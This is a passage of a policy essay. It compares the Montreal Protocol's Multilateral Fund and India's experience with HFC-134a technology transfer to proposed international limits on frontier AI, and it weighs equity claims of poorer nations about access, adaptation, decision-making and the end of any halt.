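India got the Multilateral Fund, which governments created at the London meeting. Industrialised countries use it to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing ones. Each group has seven seats on the fund's Executive Committee, so donors cannot outvote recipients. India had asked for $1 billion, but donors offered $240 million for 1991 to 1993, including $80 million that depended on India and China joining.

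Each government also promised to take practicable steps to get the best substitutes and related technology to developing countries quickly, under "fair and most favourable conditions". But companies owned the patents, and the promise did not bind them. According to a draft study in the treaty records of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, developing economies were especially vulnerable when outsiders suddenly changed which technologies they could get. Under another London clause, developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. Governments repeated this condition in the climate convention two years later.

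The fund's list of payable costs was more precise. It covered importing substitutes, converting factories that used CFCs, and building new plants to make the substitutes, including the cost of patents, royalties and training. The committee also had to consider how a country could avoid deindustrialisation and the loss of export income. In principle, India could ask the fund to pay for a replacement industry.

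### What the fund paid for

The Hindu reported that donors had pledged $2.7 billion by 2010. The treaty has almost ended CFC production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The phase-out was faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* by the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. Early estimates put the price of HFC-134a, the main replacement for the CFC in refrigerators, at three to eight times the CFC price. By 2015 it cost about twice as much, adjusted for inflation.

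Most CFCs didn't need a new chemical to replace them. Seidel and colleagues cite estimates that related chemicals replaced only 15% to 20% of ozone-destroying substances. Recycling, leak repair and quite different products accounted for the rest. In India, CFCs cost two to three times as much as the hydrocarbon gas that could replace them in spray cans, so insecticide makers began to switch before India joined the treaty.

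Most of India's early funding helped companies use substitutes. By July 1998 the committee had approved about $49 million for Indian projects, including $19.4 million for refrigeration, $17.2 million for foam and only $2.2 million for chemical production. The funding also arrived slowly, and Indian projects had received about $15 million by the end of 1997.

The committee then approved larger sums for closing CFC plants, totaling $275 million for five countries, including $150 million for China and $82 million for India. It based India's payment largely on lost profits and counted only the capacity that producers had used. Indian producers said they ran at no more than half capacity, so they could expect nothing for the rest. According to *A case of myopia?*, a critical article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, four producers were to receive $80 million of India's money.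 The agreement with India also ruled out further payments for building plants to make alternatives to CFCs.

### The price of HFC-134a

India's CFC producers wanted to make HFC-134a because they already had customers and distributors for refrigerants. When governments signed the treaty, the chemical existed only in laboratory quantities. DuPont of the United States and ICI of Britain opened the first commercial plants in 1990. The Indian companies hoped to buy the technology outright, keep control of their businesses and export what they made.

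Jayashree Watal reports in her case study for Jha and Hoffmann that an unnamed multinational asked one Indian producer for $25 million for its HFC-134a technology. It also suggested a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or a deal that restricted Indian exports. The Indian side thought the technology was worth at most $8 million if HFC-134a sold for $4.50 a kilogram, and no more than $2 million after the price fell to $3 in 1997.

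Suppose a company wanted to recover the fee in five years from a plant making 4,500 tonnes a year, the size of the one that an Indian firm later ran. Ignoring interest, the fee would add to the cost of each kilogram:

$25 million ÷ (5 × 4.5 million kg) ≈ $1.11

That is more than a third of the 1997 price. An $8 million fee would have added 36 cents, and a $2 million fee only 9 cents.

The owner's price was high but perhaps not absurd, since experts working for the World Bank had estimated $10 million to $25 million. The figures come from interviews with Indian industry, and later accounts, including Down To Earth's, appear to repeat them. But the cost of research does not easily explain a limit on exports. Indian producers believed that the owners feared a new competitor. When Indian companies sought a patented substitute for halons, they met similar resistance from its owners, who wanted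 majority control.

The fund did not fill the gap, although its list of payable costs included royalties and patents and it paid for a few licences elsewhere. Down To Earth's *The gas game* is therefore too sweeping in claiming that the fund would not pay for royalties and patents. But according to an Executive Committee report, the fund's policies might not always cover the fees that companies negotiated, and for a time the committee concentrated on closing plants.

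Two Indian producers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, helped pay a public laboratory in Hyderabad to develop its own process. Donors would support such research only if India promised never to ask for money to buy technology in that sector. India thought this condition was too strict because the research might fail, so the companies and the government paid for the research themselves.

SRF began making HFC-134a in 2006, four years before India's deadline for ending CFC production, and later expanded its capacity from 4,500 to 17,000 tonnes a year. China used $17 million of the money it received for ending CFC production to help a Chinese company build a 5,000-tonne plant that used the company's own patented process. By 2015 developing countries made about half of the world's HFC-134a, most of it in China.

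CEEW, an Indian research institute, concludes that patents have not stopped developing countries from expanding production, because the patents often expire during the ten-year delay. Watal had expected most of the HFC-134a patents to last beyond 2010. Production in developing countries grew rapidly from around 2005, after the first patents expired, but Seidel and colleagues could not tell whether patents or weak local demand had held it back. SRF still started production 16 years after DuPont and ICI. The ten-year delay probably helped SRF more than the promise of favourable conditions did.

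SRF's new product, HFC-134a, also turned out to be temporary. It does not deplete the ozone layer, but a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 1,360 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (Du Toit, 2023). In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) too. DuPont and Honeywell had already patented potential replacements, according to Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other*. This time Chinese plants, in partnership with multinationals, were among the first to make the replacements.

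### What AI proposals offer

Scher and colleagues offer poorer countries much less than the London terms did, because their draft treaty includes no fund to pay for the AI infrastructure they suggest sharing. Other researchers have written in more detail about "benefit sharing", or efforts to spread AI's gains between countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the options into sharing resources such as chips, data and engineers, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing income.

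A country could use the same chips to run, adapt or train a model, so these categories don't show whether it would gain an industry. The table sorts the offers by what the recipient could do with them.

| What the offer supplies | Ozone treaty | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Imported HFC-134a | Cheap subscriptions, or a shared model that members use over the internet |
| The means to adapt it | Equipment to convert a refrigerator factory | Open weights, local-language data, chips for running and adjusting models |
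| The means to make it | A plant that produces HFC-134a | Large training clusters, training methods, experienced engineers |
| Money | Compensation for lost CFC profits | A share of AI companies' profits or taxes, or a development fund |

Selling the product may sometimes be enough. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) accepts ordinary market access where prices do not unduly limit use, and finds that markets have already spread some consumer AI widely. But it calls for investment in the infrastructure people need to run AI, and notes proposals for international partnerships to widen access to computing power and talent.

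Governments could also build a model together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses such a model, which members could use over the internet or receive through licensed national bodies. It compares this to a central uranium enrichment plant, which could supply countries with reactor fuel without teaching them to enrich uranium. If Kenya could use the model only over the internet, it would risk another cut-off like the one in June 2026. A Kenyan body that held the weights would avoid that risk and could also adapt the model to Swahili.

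*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on proposals for several states to build large computing centres for the Global South. Operators would report how much computation each training run used and whether the model had passed safety tests. With these checks, a shared centre in Nairobi could adapt models without training any above an agreed ceiling. Its users would gain the middle rung of the World Bank's ladder, and perhaps the skills to train modest models of their own.

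*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closest to offering the means to make AI. It proposes "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, with money from new AI development funds at the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. It models technology transfer on the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to share technology with the poorest countries. Companies can still decline, as the owner of the HFC-134a process could.

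Sharing income would leave the choice to the recipient. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A long halt would make such profits much less likely, so poorer countries would do better to ask for fixed payments.

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or give powerful states a way to coerce weaker ones. It could also be unnecessary where markets would spread AI anyway. They suggest starting with digital infrastructure and with applications for health, education and other development goals. Neither requires a more capable general model, so governments could provide both under any form of restraint. But India would then get roughly the same kind of help that the Multilateral Fund gave its refrigerator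 makers, help using a technology that others had developed.

### Where the precedent fails

Substitutes now do almost every job CFCs did, so hardly anyone misses them. If general AI were halted, nothing would replace it as fully. Existing models, narrow AI and better teaching could meet many needs, much as recycling and hydrocarbons replaced most CFCs, but nothing available today could serve as a medical adviser safe enough to work without a clinician. Finke observes that most proposed limits on AI are meant to end eventually, because they forgo benefits. Governments had no similar reason to plan an end to the ban on CFCs.

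Supporters of restraint could reply that HFC-134a was not ready in 1987 either. In 1988 a panel of chemical experts concluded that the lack of worldwide limits on CFCs was the main barrier to selling substitutes, and that new substitutes would take five to ten years to reach the market. The first plants opened two years later. A limit on AI might similarly push money towards safer designs. But chemists already knew which molecule they wanted and how to test whether it was poisonous, while AI researchers have no agreed design for a safe superintelligence and no reliable test for one.

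Teaching Indian companies to make HFC-134a also posed little danger to the ozone layer, since they already knew how to make CFCs. With AI, permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment. Given enough time and no inspectors, engineers could train a forbidden model on the cluster they use to adapt models to Hausa, and most of what they learn below the ceiling would help them above it.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses as a model, is a closer parallel. Its members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can receive peaceful nuclear technology in return. But peaceful technology can still help a weapons programme. Canada supplied India, a non-member, with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Inspectors could watch a shared data centre far more closely than Canada watched that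 reactor, but nobody could take back training methods once engineers had learned them. Countries in an AI treaty could therefore share the means to adapt models freely, but they could safely share the means to make models only up to the limit the treaty sets.

A ten-year delay for latecomers would also be riskier with AI than it was with CFCs. Developing countries made only a small part of the world's CFCs in 1986, and each extra tonne did a little more damage. With AI, a single model might cause the catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent. Negotiators could still allow a delay for models well short of that danger, for example by letting India train models for a few years with as much compute as was used for the open models already in use around the world. But better training methods get more capability from the same compute, so the delay would have to be short unless the treaty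 also held those methods back.

The Multilateral Fund's method of calculating compensation would be hard to copy too. The Fund could estimate lost profits because CFC plants had accounts and sales. Sarvam might be able to show plans for a larger model, but Nigeria could show no lost AI business, whatever it may be owed.

An AI treaty could be more specific than the London promise on technology. It could set how many chip-hours each poorer member would receive, the highest price suppliers could charge, and the right to adapt models and export the results. An independent panel could settle disputes. In the 1990s India argued that owners should be obliged to transfer technology on fair terms, and that the Multilateral Fund should compensate owners who could not afford to. For HFC-134a, the gap between the owner's price and India's first estimate was $17 million, about a fifth of what the fund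 later approved for closing India's CFC plants.

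## How the equity argument changes when the subject is AI

Most poorer nations have no AI industry that a limit would close, so their case depends on how much of the climate argument about coal also applies to AI.

| Premise | Coal | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries have used up more than their share of something limited | True of the atmosphere | Mostly false, though models exempt from a cap come close |
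| Poorer countries need the technology to escape poverty | True, but less so as solar power gets cheaper | True of many uses of existing AI, uncertain for more capable AI |
| They could produce it themselves if nobody stopped them | True of India and several others | True of China, partly true of India, perhaps true of others later |
| Rich countries have more money and technology with which to help | True | True |

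### No carbon budget for AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and the harm adds up across countries, but training runs don't add up in this way. When OpenAI trains a model, Kenya is still as free to train one as before. The gravest dangers also depend more on how capable the best model is than on the world's total computing. If 100 countries each trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have 100 models of roughly the same ability, whereas one country using all 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run might produce a far more dangerous model.

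Agarwal and Narain wanted equal allowances per head that countries could trade. With AI, trading would defeat the limit, because a rich buyer could collect enough allowances to train the model governments wanted to prevent.

Models that a cap exempts resemble a used-up stock, since their owners keep something that latecomers are forbidden to make. But the treaty creates this scarcity, and negotiators could remove much of the unfairness by requiring owners to share access. Early developers have also made training more efficient, which lowers the amount of compute a treaty can safely allow latecomers. Unlike carbon dioxide, though, the more efficient methods also help latecomers.

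### Which uses of AI meet basic needs?

Shue gave priority to the emissions that people need for survival or a decent life. By the same test, basic uses of AI include a monsoon forecast for a smallholder in Telangana and a message that sends a pregnant woman in Kenya to a clinic. An advertising agency's image generator is a luxury, whether the agency is in New York or Mumbai.

Limits on AI can be more selective than closing a coal plant, because governments can restrict the training of new models and still let people run the old ones. Both the forecast and the message would still be available.

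Cheap substitutes weaken the claim, as they do for coal, so more capable AI is a basic need only where existing AI, or a nurse with a telephone, can't do the job. A child in a malarial district needs a better vaccine than the world now has. But nobody knows whether better AI would produce one, or how soon, so a halt would deprive the child of a chance at a vaccine, not a certainty. Indermit Gill thinks the chance is good. In his foreword to the World Bank study, he writes that development progress has fallen to a 75-year low and that nothing else in view offers as much upside as AI. Most of the tools he recommends are small ones that a cap on training would not affect.

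A large national model rarely meets a basic need that a foreign model couldn't, so the case for it rests on the claim to production. Few countries could make that claim today, though DeepSeek's history suggests that more could in time. The claim also gets stronger the longer the limit lasts. A two-year pause would delay India's industry, but a thirty-year halt might prevent industries from forming in countries that no one now considers candidates.

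### The duty to pay

The premise about means applies unchanged to AI because it doesn't depend on fault. The United States is better able to pay for Malawi's clinics whether or not it has wronged Malawi.

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, go further and argue that closing the gap in AI is a legal duty. They rely on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in which states promise to cooperate and recognise everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. They would judge any arrangement by who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer states gain capacity of their own. China has ratified the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the legal argument is weakest against the country with the largest AI industry, although the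 moral argument from ability to pay still applies there.

### Blocking and not supplying

A shopkeeper who won't sell a man a ladder treats him less badly than a guard who confiscates the one he built. Most people think that stopping someone from getting a thing needs a stronger justification than failing to provide it. It is tempting to match this difference to the one between production and access, as though a limit could only block producers such as India and could only fail to supply everyone else. But the two differences are separate:

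| | The country would have made the AI | Others would have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forbids it | India may not train a model above the ceiling | A start-up in Lagos can't get a better Chinese model, because DeepSeek may not train one |
| Someone declines to supply it | A chip company serves its American customers first, and India's training run has to wait | Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos to an Indian payment network |

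If a treaty halted AI development worldwide, a start-up in Lagos might lose only access, but the treaty would have blocked a deal that DeepSeek was willing to make with it. Similarly, a navy that stops medicine from reaching a country is blocking it even if the country has no drug factories. A poorer nation without an AI laboratory could therefore have a stronger complaint against a worldwide halt than against Anthropic's choice of customers, which leaves other companies free to supply it.

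This suggests that whoever enforces a ban on other people's production owes them access to the product. A city that forbids households to dig wells, because too many would drain the shared groundwater, should pipe water to those households. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology follows a similar pattern.

The most serious objection is that nobody has a right to endanger others. A council that stops a man from storing explosives in his flat owes him nothing in return. Similarly, if a large training run could kill people in other countries, a state that prevents it takes away nothing the developer was entitled to.

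The objection succeeds for a truly dangerous run. But a ceiling set in FLOP also forbids harmless runs, such as an Indian one slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. India would then give up a harmless project to provide a margin of safety for everyone. The British government was right to kill healthy animals to stop foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, but it still paid the farmers. India would have a similar claim to models at least as good as the one it gave up, and the enforcers could meet that claim cheaply while such models remain in use. The claim is stronger if the enforcers keep for themselves what they forbid to India.

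Another defect of the principle is that, read literally, it gives access to India, which could have built a model, but nothing to Chad, which needs help more. It should also cover countries that others would have supplied if not for the ban. Even then, it can't give anyone access to models that were never trained because of a halt. Chad's claim to assistance with electricity, phones and clinics rests on its need and on other countries' wealth, so it would exist without any ban.

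### The cost of delay

Some people think that the poor would lose most from waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when:

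(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

Bostrom doesn't recommend a gamble at those odds. His later models allow for safety research and for people's dislike of large gambles. In most cases, the best delay in these models is no more than a few years. In many, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study.

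Bostrom also argues that people with worse prospects should want an earlier launch. Old and sick people may not live to see a later one, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier. He considers the objection that poorer countries have young populations, who can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap narrows when he compares the years that people of all ages have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

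Suppose superintelligence would leave everyone with 60 more years to live, rather than 1,400. Someone who now expects 40 should accept up to a 33% risk of death from the launch, and someone who expects 30 should accept up to 50%. But this assumes that both receive the treatment. If the first person lived in a country with only a one in ten chance of getting it, their average after a successful launch would be 42 years, and the acceptable risk would fall below 5%. Under the 1,400-year assumption it would still be 77%, so the result depends heavily on how much the treatment extends life. Bostrom says that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he leaves that question outside his paper. How the benefits are distributed may matter more for Malawi than the launch date.

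Bostrom's timing models also exaggerate the harm of a short delay. They use a death rate of one person in 40 each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years of life but is higher than the present rate. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or one person in 130. At most about 1.5% of the people now alive would die because of a two-year pause, even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during it. Considering only people now alive, the pause would break even if it lowered the risk of killing everyone by about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of them will die over thirty years, so a halt of that length would have to lower the risk by about 25 points. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper, and counting them would make waiting more attractive.

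In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and abhorrent. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than his students.

Gill's case for urgency doesn't depend on superintelligence. He advises developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity, and to worry about arriving late to another technological revolution. When the first Industrial Revolution began, he writes, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India, and by the end of the 20th century it was ten times as rich. But apart from the effects of British rule, India fell behind because it lacked machines that Britain already had. The comparison therefore supports adopting existing AI quickly, but it doesn't show that poorer countries need California companies to invent the next model sooner.

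Faster AI progress also does not guarantee poorer countries a share of the benefits. Fortune (2026) reports Gill's own warning in June that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The 24 poorest economies have less than a tenth of 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and leading models are trained on very little text in the languages of about half the world's people. A catastrophe would also reach poorer countries. More than four-fifths of the people it could kill live in low- and middle-income countries, so a government that left others to worry about the risk would also let them decide how much danger its citizens face.

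### Risks that other people impose

The other view is that equity favours restraint, because frontier developers endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The developers partly concede this. Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that no member would choose this threat and none could contain it alone.

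People impose small risks on one another all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians eat food delivered by lorry, vote for the people who set speed limits, and can sue a careless driver. A farmer in Malawi gets little from frontier AI, has no vote on how Californian companies build it, and could not be compensated if it killed everyone.

Effoduh and colleagues cite a projection that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which developing countries other than China would receive $1.7 trillion. That is about $300 per person in those countries and $5,000 per person elsewhere. The projection predates ChatGPT, so the exact sums mean little, but the gains seem likely to be divided about as unevenly, while the harm from a global catastrophe would be spread much more evenly.

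Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks that a private company whose work might kill everyone should have to prove its safety at least as thoroughly as the makers of airliners and nuclear plants do. He also thinks it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral outsider agrees. In his invented example of a race to build superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. A government might accept some of the extra danger for a chance to lead the world afterwards, though Carlsmith argues that even a racer could rationally prefer to go slowly. Malawi has no chance of leading the world this way, so it has more reason than either racer to want both to slow down.

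In climate politics, the Marshall Islands and Fiji wanted stricter limits on coal because they had done little to cause the danger and could do little to escape it. If the danger from AI is real, their complaint fits general AI better than India's complaint about limits on coal plants does. It won't persuade anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible.

Restraint also imposes losses without consent. If a halt delayed a malaria vaccine, a mother in Chad whose child died during the delay would not have agreed to it. Lack of consent therefore can't decide between restraint and development, so the decision has to depend on the size of the losses. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the benefit of a short slowdown easily outweighs the losses to people in poorer nations. A halt of decades needs much stronger evidence that the danger is large and that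 more time would reduce it.

Who controls AI during a halt also matters. Carlsmith worries that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, which distributes open models, told the Security Council that the biggest risk is unequal power over AI, including between a few countries and the rest (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). His business benefits from openness, but the worry is reasonable. If two governments kept the best models and everyone else had to ask permission, poorer nations would have traded some danger of catastrophe for a danger of domination.

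### A voice in the decision

Whichever view is right about their interests, people in poorer nations have a claim to help decide, because they bear the consequences. They currently have little say. The World Bank used 2024 UN data to track membership in seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 states and 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its Western group. The initiatives include principles that the G20 adopted, so India, Brazil and South Africa had at least some part in them. Only a third of the members of the main international committee for AI standards come from developing countries.

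The UN does better on representation. It chose the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. They include experts from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Senegal and Uganda, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chairs the panel with Bengio. But the panel assesses evidence and can't limit anything. Its first report found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

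At the UN this year, developing countries have mostly asked for influence and help, not a right to build frontier models. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Iran said developing countries' voices must be heard, and that China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The South Centre (2026), a research body run by developing countries, urged the panel to study AI's effects, its governance and how to share its benefits. These statements don't show what poorer governments think of a halt, because a government may want both more AI and more control over it, and Iran and China speak for themselves as well as for poorer countries.

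At the Security Council, Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger rules and cooperation across borders. But according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), the United States opposed a global regulator, and its representative urged governments to build their own expertise instead. That expertise would give Nigeria little control over a laboratory in California. Nigeria's leverage is limited even at home. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country.

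Poorer nations have more to bargain with than these examples suggest. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir argues that countries outside the race can't enforce a pause but can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. He doubts that the great powers will agree to a pause. If they did, they would need other countries' help, since a developer could move its chips to a data centre in any state with enough electricity and no inspectors. Governments that agreed to keep such data centres out could ask for a say in return.

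Poorer nations don't need a vote on every inspection, because a small technical body can judge more quickly whether a cluster is running a forbidden job. But it is not a purely technical question how much danger is acceptable, which projects deserve exemptions or when the limits should end. A committee with equal seats for richer and poorer members, like the Multilateral Fund's, would suit these decisions. To prevent deadlock in an emergency, the technical body could tighten a limit at once and let the full committee confirm or cancel the change within a few months.

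### The argument restated for AI

The climate argument was that poorer nations should get room to emit and money to switch fuels. For AI, a better argument starts from the fact that people in poorer nations are exposed to the danger of frontier models and would also bear part of the burden of limiting them, but have had little influence over either. This argument supports four claims against whoever sets the limits.

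1. They should let people in poorer nations use the AI that remains legal, at prices those people can afford and without the threat of a sudden cut-off. They may withhold dangerous abilities, but should choose users by need and trustworthiness, not nationality. Chad has this claim as much as India does.
2. They should leave room to adapt. A laboratory should be free to retrain existing models in local languages, run them on its own machines and sell the results. For India, this room should extend to training models no more dangerous than the ones already in general use.
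3. They should share the decisions about acceptable risk, exemptions and changes to the ceiling with the countries that have to live under it.
4. They should state how the limits will end, with conditions that outsiders can check and a date by which members must vote to continue. Without these, a safety measure could fix today's ranking of countries for good.

The limits should also bind the countries that enforce them. Bostrom warns that a pause that exempts national security could push AI work from civilian into military hands, and poorer nations would then give up medical advances while the great powers improved their weapons.

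None of this gives India a right to train whatever American companies have trained. If a model would endanger everyone, neither country should build it, and an unfair American exemption should be ended rather than extended to India.
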